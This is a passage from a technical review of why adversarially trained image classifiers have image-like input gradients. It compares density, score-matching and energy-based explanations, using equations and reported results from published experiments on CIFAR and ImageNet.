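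We can see what the trace does from the way Srinivas and Fleuret approximate it. They take a class's logit as a log density and compare its value at an image with its value at noisy copies:

tr ∇²f_y(x) ≈ (2/σ²) E[ f_y(x + v) − f_y(x) ], with v Gaussian noise of variance σ²

Score matching therefore favours a network whose logits are lower for a noisy photograph than for a clean one, whereas robust training favours one that still gives the correct label a high probability. If we treated log p(y|x) as the log density, its curvature would have the opposite sign in the noisy cross-entropy to its sign in the score-matching objective.

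A network's implicit density can be much lower at a noisy copy of a photograph than at the photograph itself, even if the label probabilities are the same for both. A robust classifier could therefore be a good model of images, but its training loss would be just as low if the density were higher at the noisy copy.

Many networks use the ReLU activation, which makes their logits piecewise linear in the pixels, so the Hessian is zero almost everywhere. Srinivas and Fleuret had to use softplus, a smooth activation, to keep the trace of the Hessian from vanishing. They also found that the trace could decrease without bound, because a finite training set allows the model to form an ever sharper peak at each image. They added a small penalty on the squared trace to prevent this.

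Smooth activations also matter for gradient penalties that have no trace term. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) reports that such penalties work well on modern architectures only when the activation is smooth. Smoothness may matter here more because it makes a network easier to train with a gradient penalty than because of any connection to density.

*Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* adds something close to the missing term. It trains its robust classifier with ordinary and adversarial losses plus a gradient alignment loss, which adds a little Gaussian noise to the input and trains the classifier's gradient to point opposite that noise. This resembles the product of score and noise in denoising score matching. But the alignment loss uses cosine similarity, which ignores the gradient's length, so it can train the gradient to match a score's direction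 but not its size. Adding this loss suggests that the designers did not expect adversarial training alone to produce this alignment.

The link in the other direction is more secure. Thiry and Guth point out that if a classifier's posterior gradient is a scaled difference between two denoisers, training the denoisers directly regularises that gradient. So fitting a density by denoising can restrain a classifier's gradients, even though the converse doesn't hold.

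### When a derivative penalty does recover the score

The absence of a trace term is not always fatal. Alain and Bengio (2014), in *What Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn from the Data-Generating Distribution*, studied autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their own input. They penalised the derivatives of the reconstruction r(x):

E[ ‖r(x) − x‖² + λ‖∇r(x)‖² ]

They proved that for small λ the best reconstruction is approximately

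r(x) ≈ x + λ s(x)

So a squared derivative penalty can recover the full score of the data if it is paired with the right loss. The penalty depends on the density because it is averaged over the data. Quick changes in r add less to the penalty where data are rare than where they are common, so the best compromise between the loss and the penalty shifts each reconstruction toward the denser side.

The same calculation for a classifier gives much less. Take one output f(x) with squared loss, and let η(x) be the average label at x, which is what the network would output without a penalty. If f can be any smooth function, the best one for small λ is

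f(x) ≈ η(x) + λ [ Δη(x) + ∇η(x)·s(x) ]

where Δη is the trace of the Hessian of η. The score of the data does appear, but only through its component along ∇η. An autoencoder has one output per pixel value, and since each output should equal its own input, together they recover every component of the score. A CIFAR-10 classifier has ten outputs that should sum to one, so its corrections contain at most nine components of a score that has 3,072. A gradient penalty on a classifier is therefore sensitive to the density of images, but far too weakly to amount to learning it.

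### What the shift leaves undetermined

Adding the same function g(x) to every logit changes the implicit density of images but not the adversarial loss or any penalty on the loss gradient. So we can give a network with the lowest possible adversarial loss any implicit density p(x) without raising that loss.

This rules out the strongest version of the conjecture, that minimising an adversarial cross-entropy is enough to force the implicit density of images to match the data. A proof of a weaker version would have to be about the posterior gradient, which the shift doesn't affect, or use something other than the objective, such as the architecture or which of several equally good solutions gradient descent reaches.

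A penalty on the logit gradients is different, because it changes when g(x) does. To see which density it favours, write each logit as log p(y|x) + log p(x) plus a constant, and average the squared logit gradients with the predicted probabilities as weights:

Σ_y p(y|x) ‖∇f_y(x)‖² = Σ_y p(y|x) ‖∇ log p(y|x)‖² + ‖∇ log p(x)‖²

The cross term vanishes because the weighted average of the posterior gradients is the gradient of Σ_y p(y|x), and that sum is always one, so its gradient is zero. A penalty on logit gradients therefore does act on the density of images, but it flattens it. Among networks that make the same predictions, the penalty is smallest for the one that assigns every image the same density, which is the a = 0 solution again.

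This makes one finding in Srinivas and Fleuret harder to interpret. They were surprised that networks trained with a gradient penalty generated more recognisable images than networks trained with score matching. They took this to mean that the penalty implicitly models the data density, but did not explain how. The penalty could instead have improved the images by smoothing the differences between classes, without bringing the implicit density any closer to the true data density.

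### An exact match for linear models

In one simple case, penalised training produces exactly the gradient that a pair of fitted densities would give. Srinivas and colleagues discuss linear models trained with squared loss and a penalty on the weights. Such a model outputs w·x, so its input gradient is w at every image, and penalising the weights is the same as penalising the gradient:

E[(w·x − y)²] + λ‖w‖²

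Now suppose there are two equally common Gaussian classes with labels +1 and −1, means μ and −μ, and the same covariance Σ. Setting the derivative to zero gives

w = (Σ + μμᵀ + λI)⁻¹ μ

The term μμᵀ changes only the length of w, so w is proportional to (Σ + λI)⁻¹μ. Next, blur both classes with Gaussian noise of variance λ, so that each has covariance Σ + λI. The difference between their scores is

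∇ log p_λ(x|+) − ∇ log p_λ(x|−) = 2 (Σ + λI)⁻¹ μ

The two directions are identical because adding noise of variance λ to the input of a linear model raises its average squared loss by exactly λ‖w‖². Bishop's result therefore holds here for any amount of noise. In the earlier example with a coarse pattern and a faint detail, λ = 0.25 gives the gradient that lies 25.7° from the visible axis.

Adversarial training gives the same family of directions. For a linear classifier, the worst L2 perturbation of size ε reduces y(w·x) by exactly ε‖w‖, for any ε. With the logistic loss, the average loss on the two Gaussian classes then depends on w only through w·μ − ε‖w‖ and wᵀΣw. Setting its derivative to zero shows that the best w is proportional to (Σ + cI)⁻¹μ, where c > 0 depends on ε. This holds when ε < ‖μ‖. For larger ε, the best w is zero, so the classifier's output doesn't depend on the image.

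This is the strongest mathematical support for the density explanation, but the classifier matches only the difference between two class scores. Each class's score points back toward that class's mean, so it depends on x. Subtracting one score from the other cancels x and removes any information about which images are common. The match also requires the classes to have the same covariance. If the covariances differ, the difference between the scores varies from image to image, but a linear model's gradient is the same for every image.

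Srinivas and colleagues use the linear model to argue that, with the weight penalty, w is a weighted sum of the training images and so has no component in directions orthogonal to all of them. In practice this may exclude very few directions, because the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 almost certainly span all 3,072 dimensions. The penalty's more gradual effect is to stop the model from relying heavily on directions in which images hardly vary.

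They extend the idea to deep networks by assuming that photographs lie near a curved surface of much lower dimension, the data manifold. A gradient penalty applies equally in all directions. It conflicts with the cross-entropy along the manifold, where the network has to change its output from one image to another. It doesn't conflict perpendicular to the manifold, so training can remove that part of the gradient without reducing accuracy. They acknowledge that the argument may not be exact when some variation along the manifold is unrelated to the label. If the argument is roughly right, robust training could remove the noise from a gradient without fitting the probability distribution over the manifold.

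### Smoothing one class or all images

Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) raise a further objection in *Regulating Model Reliance on Non-Robust Features by Smoothing Input Marginal Density*. They note that penalising the gradient of the labelled class's logit smooths the implicit density within that class, p(x|y), and argue that the network can still rely on fragile features that matter for other classes. They instead penalise the gradient of the implicit log-density of all images, ∇ log p(x).

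Yang and colleagues tested this on BlockMNIST, in which each picture contains a handwritten digit and an uninformative block, placed at random above or below the digit. A good classifier should ignore the block. They measured how important the block's pixels were to the network using integrated gradients, a method that adds up the gradient along a path from a blank input to the actual one. They call this importance "feature leakage", and lower values are better.

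| Training | Feature leakage | Accuracy under L2 attack | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.657 | 73.57% | 99.12% |
| Logit gradient penalty | 3.461 | 83.46% | 94.56% |
| Penalty on ∇ log p(x) | 2.259 | 85.41% | 93.05% |
| Adversarial, single step | 3.324 | 87.48% | 99.02% |
| Adversarial, PGD | 2.313 | 92.75% | 98.97% |

The logit gradient penalty reduced leakage by only 5%, while the penalty on ∇ log p(x) reduced it by 38%. The reason for this gap is less clear. The gradient of log p(x) is a weighted average of the logit gradients, so when a network is almost certain of the correct label, it is nearly the same as the labelled class's logit gradient. The two penalties should therefore differ mainly on images about which the network is unsure, and the gap must come from those images or from details of the training. The penalty on ∇ log p(x) also lacks the trace term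 used in score matching. It flattens the density of images without fitting it to the data, so a network can become less sensitive to irrelevant pixels without becoming a better density model.

A single-step attack is close to the first-order expansion, and the network trained against it leaked about as much as the one trained with a gradient penalty. Training against PGD reduced leakage by 37%, so much of its benefit on this dataset seems to come from effects that the first-order expansion leaves out. Yang and colleagues suggest that searching from a random starting point over several steps makes the perturbation less dependent on the labelled class.

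They also compared score matching and gradient penalties directly, on two datasets with misleading correlations. In CelebA-Hair, most blond celebrities are women, so networks tend to use gender to predict hair colour and often misclassify blond men. Accuracy on each network's worst group was 49.9% after ordinary training, 59.8% with score matching and 82.7% with a gradient penalty. The standard deviations for the last two were 7.6 and 3.6 points, so the gap between them is probably not due to chance. On Waterbirds, which places birds against misleading land or water backgrounds, both methods scored 58.2%, below the 62.9% from ordinary training. If a gradient penalty were effectively the same as score matching, the two should have had similar effects on both datasets.

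## Adversarial training read as the shaping of an energy function

One way to train an energy-based model without score matching is to search for images to which the model gives too much probability, raise their energy, and lower the energy of real images. Adversarial training also alternates between searching for images and correcting the network on them. Two explanations of why robust classifiers can generate images start from this resemblance.

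### The loss as a difference between two energies

When Grathwohl and colleagues read logits as log densities, each labelled image gets two energies. The joint energy E(x, y) = −f_y(x) is minus the logit of class y. The marginal energy is the E(x) of the implicit density, which is the same whatever the label. The cross-entropy is the difference between them:

L(x, y) = −f_y(x) + log Σ_k exp(f_k(x)) = E(x, y) − E(x)

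In the earlier example with logits 2, 1 and 0, the loss of 0.41 is the joint energy of −2 minus the marginal energy of −2.41. An attack can therefore raise the loss by raising the joint energy, lowering the marginal energy, or both. Training on the attacked image then lowers the difference. The loss constrains only this difference, since adding the same function to every logit shifts both energies equally.

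### Flattening the energy around real images

Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers*, argue that attacks find points of high joint energy close to real images, and that training then lowers the energy at those points. After many repetitions, the joint energy is low and flat around the data, so descending it from a random start should end near real images. Standard energy-based training instead descends the energy to find low-energy samples, then raises their energy.

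To check this, Zhu and colleagues tracked the joint and marginal energies during 50 epochs of adversarial training on CIFAR-10. The attacks raised the joint energy, and the parameter updates lowered it again. The effect of the updates on the marginal energy, E(x), fluctuated around zero, and they conclude that classification training does not optimise E(x) well.

However, the cross-entropy predicts this pattern by itself. Suppose that training could move each logit freely, and write p_k for the predicted probability of class k. A small step of size η down the loss then changes the energies by

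change in E(x, y) = −η(1 − p_y)

change in E(x) = η(Σ_k p_k² − p_y)

The joint energy always falls. The marginal energy rises by 0.34η if the correct class has probability 0.2 and the other two have 0.7 and 0.1, but falls by 0.16η if the correct class has probability 0.7 and the other two have 0.2 and 0.1. Real networks share parameters between images, so this is only a rough guide. Still, cross-entropy training would be expected to produce the measured changes whether or not the network is learning a density.

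Random noise provides a better test. If adversarial training works because it trains on high-energy points near the data, then training on random noise should also work, though less efficiently, because most random directions raise the energy only a little. Zhu and colleagues trained ordinary classifiers at three noise levels, which had almost no effect on their accuracy on clean images. At 24 out of 255, the classifiers generated recognisable cars, birds and ships. At 16 the outline of a ship was visible, and at 8 the objects were hard to make out. The prediction held, but the denoiser identity also implies that a classifier trained on noisy images should have image-like gradients, so the result fits both explanations.

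They also designed Joint Energy Adversarial Training (JEAT), whose attacks raise the joint energy directly. The table compares it with an ordinary robust classifier and with a joint energy-based classifier (JEM), which Grathwohl and colleagues trained to model images from the start. The last two columns give Hyvärinen's score-matching objective for the joint and marginal energies, where lower is better.

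| Training | Inception Score | Fréchet distance | Objective, joint | Objective, marginal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | – | 6.97 | 23.08 |
| Adversarial | 7.50 | 60.90 | 2.83 | 3.12 |
| JEM | 8.66 | 38.40 | 0.330 | 1.44 |
| JEAT | 8.80 | 38.24 | 0.023 | 0.15 |

Most of the rise in Inception Score from 7.50 to 8.80 came from modelling the density explicitly, so the rise is not evidence that adversarial training fits a density. Besides training on attacks, JEAT adds −log p(x) to the loss and trains that term with Langevin samples. JEM, which has the same term but no attacks, does nearly as well. Zhu and colleagues also tried the new attacks without the density term. That version had an Inception Score of 7.91 and a Fréchet distance of 56.85, according to a table in *Shedding More Light on Robust Classifiers under the lens of Energy-based Models* (Mirza, Briglia and colleagues, 2024).

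Adversarial training improves the marginal score-matching value from 23.08 to 3.12, but by this measure all four networks still fit the data worse than a model that treats all images as equally probable. The objective is zero for such a flat density and negative for any density that fits better, and every value in the table is positive. In the earlier one-dimensional example, the correct model scored −0.5. Adversarial training seems to have made the gradients shorter without making them more accurate. If the networks used ReLU activations, the trace term for the joint energy is zero almost everywhere, so the joint column measures only gradient length.

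Training flattens the energy within the small radius that the attacks can reach, but generating an image from a random start means crossing a much larger region. Flatness near photographs doesn't explain why the gradient farther away should point toward a realistic image.

### Adversarial examples in place of model samples

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Contrastive Energy-based Model for Understanding the Generative Ability*, start from maximum likelihood, the standard way to fit a density. The joint log density is log p(x, y) = f_y(x) − log Z. The derivative of log Z with respect to the parameters θ is the average of the logit's derivative over images and labels sampled from the model itself. Raising the likelihood therefore means following

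E[∇_θ f_y(x)] − E[∇_θ f_ŷ(x̂)]

where (x, y) is a training image with its label and (x̂, ŷ) is a sample from the model. The two terms cancel on average when the model matches the data.

Now add and subtract ∇_θ f_y(x̂), which applies the training image's label to the sampled image. The update splits into two parts:

consistency part: E[∇_θ f_y(x) − ∇_θ f_y(x̂)]

contrastive part: E[∇_θ f_y(x̂) − ∇_θ f_ŷ(x̂)]

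Given x̂, the model draws the label ŷ with probability p(ŷ|x̂). Averaging over ŷ turns the contrastive part into

E[ ∇_θ f_y(x̂) − Σ_k p(k|x̂) ∇_θ f_k(x̂) ] = E[ ∇_θ log p(y|x̂) ]

This is the usual cross-entropy update, applied to the image x̂ with the label y. If x̂ is an adversarial example made from x, the update is exactly that of adversarial training.

The derivation also suggests why ordinary classifiers are poor generators. If we replace x̂ with the training image, the consistency part disappears and the contrastive part becomes ordinary classifier training. Training then doesn't include the images that the network's implicit density makes too probable, so nothing in it lowers their probability.

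Adversarial training uses only the contrastive part, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. The consistency part, which it omits, raises logits at real images and lowers them at model samples. This is a serious omission for a density model, because only in the consistency part does a function added to every logit not cancel. Wang and colleagues suggest that TRADES, a popular variant of adversarial training, makes up for this omission by penalising differences between the predictions on clean and attacked images. But TRADES compares softmax probabilities, which do not change when the same function is added to every logit. It also pulls the two predictions together, while the consistency part pushes the two logits apart.

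The labels cause another difficulty. In the derivation, the sampled image x̂ is independent of the training image, so its assigned label y might be "truck" when x̂ looks like a cat. With ten equally common classes, the contrastive part trains the network to give every class a probability of 10% on the model's own samples. Adversarial training does nearly the opposite, since it trains the network to recover the original label confidently. The algebra would still work if we paired each model sample with a nearby training image, but adversarial examples could stand in for such samples only if nearly all the model's samples already lay within the attack radius of a training image. That assumes most of what the explanation is meant to show.

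### How PGD differs from a sampler

The substitution also depends on PGD producing something like samples from the model. Ignoring the projection and the rescaling of the gradient, we can write a PGD step next to a Langevin step for p(x):

PGD: x ← x − α∇E(x) + α∇E(x, y)

Langevin: x ← x − α∇E(x) + √(2α) ξ

The PGD and Langevin updates both contain the term −α∇E(x), which moves the image toward higher implicit density. PGD replaces Langevin's random noise with a push away from the labelled class, so Wang and colleagues describe it as a "(biased)" sampling method.

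The term that PGD shares with Langevin dynamics is weaker evidence than it looks that PGD samples from the classifier's implicit density. The full PGD step is −α∇log p(y|x), which depends only on the predicted class probabilities. Two classifiers with the same probabilities but completely different implicit densities would have identical PGD paths and different Langevin paths, so PGD can't sample well from both densities.

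PGD also explores only a small region around each real image. For the robust network that Wang and colleagues used, the attacks took seven steps of length 0.1 and stayed within an L2 distance of 0.5 from the image. Langevin dynamics can start from noise and, given enough small steps, cover the whole distribution. No one has proved that training on PGD's nearby examples recovers the density of the data.

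The nearest result concerns a different set-up. *Learning Energy-Based Models With Adversarial Training* (Yin, Li and Rohde) analyses a network trained to separate real images from unrelated images that PGD has modified, with no limit on the size of the change, so that the network classifies them as real. If the PGD search always succeeds, the best network outputs ½ for every image that can occur in the data and at most ½ for all others. It therefore learns which images can occur, but not how common they are. *Scalable Energy-Based Models via Adversarial Training* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends the proof to a robust classifier with this extra training objective and finds that its marginal energy is zero for every image that can occur. The paper notes that PGD with a finite number of steps does not satisfy the proof's assumptions.

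This suggests a weaker version of the density explanation, in which the energy does not have to reflect how common each photograph is. If the energy were flat over all possible photographs and higher elsewhere, its gradient at a corrupted photograph could still point back toward a clean one, and people might recognise an object in that gradient. But the proofs apply to networks trained on PGD-modified images from outside the dataset, and ordinary robust classifiers are never trained on such images.

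Wang and colleagues' framework does make a testable prediction about generation. Lowering the cross-entropy for a chosen class raises its logit but also lowers the implicit density p(x), so removing or reversing that second effect should give better pictures. They tried this on the same robust CIFAR-10 classifier that Santurkar and colleagues had used:

| Direction followed | Inception Score | Fréchet distance |
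|---|---|---|
| Lower cross-entropy | 9.26 | 56.72 |
| Higher class logit | 9.77 | 56.26 |
| Higher class logit and higher p(x) | 9.80 | 55.91 |

The methods rank as predicted, which agrees with the better images Kaur and colleagues got from logits. But the Fréchet distance fell by less than one point from the first method to the last, even though the first pushes against the implicit density and the last pushes with it. If that density were close to the real one, the difference should have been large. The best diffusion-type model in the same comparison reached 2.20.

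### Whether adversarial examples have high or low energy

Zhu and colleagues describe adversarial examples as high-energy points, while Wang and colleagues treat them as samples with high probability under the model, which would give them low energy. The descriptions are compatible because Zhu and colleagues refer to the joint energy and Wang and colleagues to the marginal energy. Beadini and Masi (2023) had already found that attacks can give adversarial examples a lower marginal energy than natural images.

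Mirza and colleagues measured both energies for an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier under a range of attacks. Untargeted PGD, which aims for any wrong class, raised the joint energy and sharply lowered the marginal energy, so the attacked images were more probable under the classifier's implicit density than the original images. Targeted PGD, which aims for a particular wrong class, raised the marginal energy instead. The Carlini–Wagner attack, which compares logits directly instead of using the cross-entropy, fooled the classifier while leaving the marginal energy almost unchanged. So the energy of an adversarial example depends largely on the attacker's loss, and an attack can succeed without making the image much more or less probable under the implicit density.

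Mirza and colleagues compared eight published robust classifiers, whose accuracy under attack ranged from 49.25% to 70.69%, and found that the marginal energies of clean and attacked images tended to be closer in the more robust networks. During standard adversarial training, the two energies stayed similar at first. Late in training, attacked images ended up at higher energy than clean ones, just as accuracy on attacked test images began to fall, a decline known as robust overfitting. A follow-up, *Understanding Adversarial Training with Energy-based Models* (Mirza, Briglia and colleagues, 2025), reports that attacked images instead have lower energy than clean ones when single-step training suddenly loses its robustness to PGD.

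With TRADES, the energies of clean and attacked images stayed close throughout. Mirza and colleagues explain this by rewriting the TRADES penalty in terms of energies, which produces the difference E(x) − E(x*), where x* is the attacked version of x. But adding the same constant to all of an image's logits doesn't change the penalty, so the penalty can't align the marginal energies by itself.

The measurements indicate that the marginal energy of robust networks varies little around photographs, even though their losses don't require this, so the architecture or the course of training must be responsible. This is some evidence that the implicit density of a robust classifier is not arbitrary. However, similar energies at a photograph and at a slightly altered copy show only that the density is smooth there, and a density that is the same for every image would pass this test perfectly.

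### Gaps between real, attacked and generated images

A more demanding test is to compare real images with images that the network generates. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Classifier Can Do More*, did this for adversarially trained networks and several joint energy-based classifiers on CIFAR-10. They also measured the average energy difference between each clean image and its attacked version:

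| Training | Mean energy gap, clean and attacked | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.18 | 0.06% |
| JEM | 5.93 | 7.28% |
| SADA-JEM, a later version | 2.66 | 43.64% |
| Adversarial | 1.46 | 55.08% |
| TRADES | 1.01 | 56.10% |

More robust networks have smaller gaps, although the sizes are not strictly comparable because a network with larger logits tends to have larger gaps. The ranking is different for generated images, whose joint energies overlapped much more with those of real images in the joint energy-based classifiers than in the adversarially trained ones.

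If adversarial training fitted the density of images, then samples drawn accurately from that density should have about the same energies as real images. Jiang and colleagues found a mismatch in robust classifiers, which counts against the strong version of the density explanation. The comparison with joint energy-based classifiers is a little unfair, since those train directly on their own generated samples to match their energies to those of real images. The generation procedure may also have failed to sample the robust classifiers' densities properly.

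Jiang and colleagues interpret adversarial examples as lying in regions of low density. However, their plots show joint energies, and a high joint energy means only that the image and its original label are an improbable combination. Mirza and colleagues found that untargeted PGD on an ordinary classifier raises the implicit density of the image itself.

Jiang and colleagues then built a training method meant to align all three kinds of image and removed its components one at a time. With only the adversarial classification loss, the Fréchet distance was 173.53. Adding a term that directly reduces the energy gap between clean and attacked images lowered it to 42.57, and adding a term for the density of real images lowered it to 39.67. Unlike the cross-entropy, both added terms change when all the logits shift by the same amount. The improvement fits the idea that a robust loss leaves something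 important undetermined, but training with only the classification loss also collapsed at epoch 41, so the poor score may have more than one cause.

Korst and Asadulaev (2022), in *Adversarial Training Improves Joint Energy-Based Generative Modelling*, combined adversarial training with joint energy-based training. The Fréchet distance (lower is better) was 85.12 for a robust classifier, 48.25 for a joint energy-based one and 41.17 for a network trained both ways. Adversarial training therefore seems to help joint energy-based training but not replace it.

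More robust classifiers do not reliably generate better images either. Among classifiers trained against limited changes to each pixel, Mirza and colleagues obtained a Fréchet distance (lower is better) of 72.15 from a standard robust network and 97.38 from a much more robust one. Of two classifiers trained with L2 attacks, the one trained with the newer method scored better, at 30.74 compared with 45.19.

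The starting image made a much bigger difference. When Mirza and colleagues generated images from random noise using the more robust of the pixel-limited classifiers, the Fréchet distance was 357.21 and the images had saturated colours and no recognisable shapes. Starting the same network from a Gaussian fitted to real images of each class reduced the distance to 64.98. Lowering the network's energy could evidently improve an image that already had roughly the right colours and layout, but it did not turn noise into a realistic image.

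## Experiments linking density fit to the look of gradients

If a network's gradients look like images because it fits the density of images well, worsening that fit should make the gradients noisier, even if the network classifies about as well as before.

### Making the density fit better or worse

Srinivas and Fleuret ran this experiment on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. They trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer network, in four ways. The first was ordinary training, and the second added a gradient penalty. The third added the score-matching objective to the cross-entropy, to pull each class's implicit density toward the data. The fourth, anti-score-matching, did the reverse by rewarding a large Hessian trace up to a cap, so that a logit tends to rise when noise corrupts the photograph.

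They then generated images from each network by starting with random inputs and adjusting them to increase the logit of a chosen class. They tested whether a separately trained classifier could recognise that class in the images.

| Training | Accuracy on test images | Generated images recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| Score matching | 72.20% | 72.75% |
| Anti-score-matching | 74.87% | 16.40% |
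| Gradient penalty | 76.60% | 80.07% |

The anti-score-matched network was more accurate than the score-matched one, but the separate classifier recognised less than a quarter as many of its images. Its logit gradients also looked the noisiest of the four networks, while those of the score-matched and penalised networks had the clearest structure. So the look of the logit gradient can change greatly while accuracy changes by a few points, and it changed in the direction the density explanation predicts.

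The recognition rate has the same weakness as the Inception Score, because images made with one classifier's gradient tend to fool other classifiers too. The separate classifier recognised 59.47% of the ordinary network's images, compared with the 1% expected from guessing. Srinivas and Fleuret do not describe any of the generated images as realistic, however.

To check that training had changed the densities, the researchers compared each logit at a photograph with its value at noisy copies, which gives the ratio of the two densities without computing Z. The ordinary network gave the noisy copies a higher density than the photographs, the reverse of what a model of photographs should do. Anti-score-matching made this worse, while score matching and the gradient penalty improved it. The results for score matching and anti-score-matching mostly confirm that the training worked, because both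 approximate the trace with the same difference in logits between photograph and noisy copy, multiplied by a constant. The gradient penalty does not use this difference, so its result is more informative, but a penalty that only flattened the density would also bring the ratio closer to one.

A bigger problem is that the experiment changes smoothness as well as density. Anti-score-matching makes the logits curve sharply upward around every photograph, so their gradients change quickly from one point to the next and might well look like static whatever density the logits imply. A cleaner experiment would change only the function that all the logits share and leave the differences between classes alone, but Srinivas and Fleuret did not try this.

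### Why the plain penalty beat score matching

The gradient penalty resembles only one of the two terms in score matching, yet it produced more recognisable images than both terms together. If density fit determined how recognisable the images were, using both terms should have produced the more recognisable ones.

The results depend partly on tuning. In an appendix, Srinivas and Fleuret tried 20 combinations of weights on the score-matching objective and the extra term that keeps the trace from diverging. The best combination beat the gradient penalty, with 85.64% of its images recognised at an accuracy of 75.37%. Only one other combination beat the penalty, and seven did worse than ordinary training. They reported a single setting for the penalty, which might also improve with tuning, so the experiment doesn't establish which method is better.

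The variation within the sweep is harder to square with the density explanation. With the stabilising weight fixed at 0.001, they lowered the weight on score matching in steps of ten:

| Weight on score matching | Accuracy on test images | Generated images recognised |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 64.57% | 58.90% |
| 0.001 | 71.37% | 40.72% |
| 0.0001 | 73.97% | 72.07% |
| 0.00001 | 75.37% | 85.64% |
| 0.000001 | 75.90% | 66.11% |

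Random variation between training runs probably does not fully explain these jumps. The sweep repeats the setting from the main experiment, and the two recognition rates were almost the same, at 72.75% and 73.39%. If image quality followed density fit, a heavier weight on the density objective should have had a more regular effect, although it also lowers accuracy. The sweep does not include a measure of how well each network fitted the density, which would have been the most useful number for testing the hypothesis.

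### Gradients that explain a different network

Srinivas and Fleuret also tested whether the gradients identify the pixels that matter. They set the pixels with the smallest gradients to the image's average colour and measured the remaining accuracy. Accuracy held up best for the score-matched and penalised networks, but that may be because these networks tolerate damaged images better. So they repeated the test using each of the four networks' gradients in turn to choose the pixels, but always classifying with the ordinary network.

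Gradients from the score-matched and penalised networks were better than the ordinary network's own gradients at identifying pixels that mattered little to the ordinary network's output. This is strange if a gradient is supposed to describe the network it comes from, but it makes more sense if these gradients mostly describe the photograph, for instance by marking where the object is. A gradient that followed the density of images would do this, but so would one that only picked out objects.

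Srinivas and Fleuret set out to explain why even ordinary networks have gradients with some structure, which Tsipras and colleagues could not see without extra processing. They suggest that stochastic gradient descent, the usual training algorithm, may contain a hidden gradient penalty. The idea is still unsettled. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) cites evidence that networks whose loss changes slowly with their parameters also have smoother input gradients, but notes that the theory connecting the two is still unclear.

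### Comparing gradients with a diffusion model's score

Nobody knows the true score for photographs, and the experiments on CIFAR-100 did not compare gradients with it. Srinivas and colleagues used the best available substitute, the score from a diffusion model. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with a gradient penalty, randomized smoothing, a related smoothness penalty or L2 adversarial training, each at a range of strengths. They did the same with adversarial training on ImageNet photographs shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, and used existing robust networks for full-size ImageNet.

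Srinivas and colleagues used LPIPS to measure how closely gradients resemble the score. LPIPS passes two images through AlexNet, an older image classifier, and compares the network's internal activations. It agrees well with people's judgements of how similar two images look, but the researchers did not check whether this holds for pictures of gradients.

On CIFAR-10, the gradients' similarity to the score rose as training put more weight on robustness, peaked, and then fell as accuracy dropped steeply. This pattern held across training methods and ten random seeds. On the small ImageNet pictures, similarity and accuracy also fell in the most robust networks. Srinivas and colleagues distinguish weak, intermediate ("Bayes-aligned") and excessive robustness, and only the intermediate networks had gradients that looked like the score.

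The peak counts against the simplest form of the density explanation, in which more robust training means a better density fit. One would roughly expect such a peak from a penalty without a trace term, because the penalty first removes noise from the gradient and eventually flattens everything else.

Srinivas and colleagues' theory is about the posterior gradient of an ideal classifier, but they measured logit gradients and compared them with the score of a class, which they call a proxy. The class score also covers the background, such as the grass behind a dog, which they expect image-like gradients to leave out. Their measurement therefore tests the density explanation, in which a logit gradient should match a class score, better than it tests their own hypothesis.

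The density explanation does fairly well on this test, but LPIPS measures how similar two pictures look, and a gradient can resemble the score while having the wrong length. The score-matching values from Zhu and colleagues do depend on length, and they were worse for a robust network than for a model that treats all images as equally probable. Srinivas and colleagues also chose the diffusion model's noise level to make its score look as good as possible. They did this before running the comparison, so they were not picking the best result, but they compared the gradients with the score of a heavily blurred density, not that of clean photographs.

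In the CIFAR-10 comparison, Srinivas and colleagues summed the logit gradients of all ten classes and compared the sum with the score from a diffusion model that ignores labels. But the score of the implicit p(x) is an average of those gradients weighted by the predicted probabilities, which can be very different from the plain sum. Each logit is f_k(x) = w_k·h(x) + b_k, where h(x) contains the features in the network's last hidden layer. The derivatives of the cross-entropy with respect to the logits sum to zero, so its derivatives with respect to the weight vectors w_k do too. Plain gradient descent on the cross-entropy therefore leaves the sum of the weight vectors at its random starting value, apart from any shrinkage by weight decay. This means the summed logit combines the features using random weights that the loss never adjusted.

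Surprisingly, the gradient of such a mixture resembles a diffusion model's score. This is probably because the features of a robust network respond to visible structure, so almost any combination of them has an image-like gradient. A well-fitted density is unlikely to be the reason. Consistent with this, Srinivas and colleagues found no qualitative difference when they instead used the predicted class's logit gradient and a class-conditional diffusion model.

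As of late 2026, nobody seems to have repeated the LPIPS comparison, but related work is consistent with parts of it. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) studies attacks that try to reconstruct a classifier's training images from the classifier itself. In the networks tested, the gradients used for reconstruction generally had more recognisable structure when the network was more robust.

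*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) compares internal features instead of gradients. On CIFAR-10, more robust classifiers tended to have features closer to those of a diffusion model. The paper points out that the more robust networks were also better at classifying clean images, which could account for the trend. Many of them had also been trained on large numbers of synthetic images, so the resemblance may come from an image generator's output.

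### Insensitivity to changes that leave the set of natural images

Srinivas and colleagues explain image-like gradients using the data manifold rather than a density. The manifold is the curved surface near which they assume photographs lie. A small change to a photograph either moves it along the surface, toward another plausible photograph, or moves it off the surface. They call a classifier off-manifold robust if it responds much less to changes off the surface than to changes along it.

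For a small change u, the output f changes by about ∇f(x)·u. Let u_off be the part of u perpendicular to the surface and ∇_off f the corresponding part of the gradient. If u is Gaussian noise, then as the noise shrinks to zero,

E[(f(x + u_off) − f(x))²] / E[(f(x + u) − f(x))²] → ‖∇_off f(x)‖² / ‖∇f(x)‖²

The left side measures relative sensitivity to changes that leave the surface, and the right side is the share of the squared gradient that points off it. So a classifier is off-manifold robust exactly when its gradient lies mostly along the surface. These are two descriptions of the same property, so neither can cause the other, although *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* treats the theorem as the mechanism behind image-like gradients. An explanation of these gradients must show why robust training reduces off-manifold sensitivity in particular, and Srinivas and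 colleagues have only informal arguments for this.

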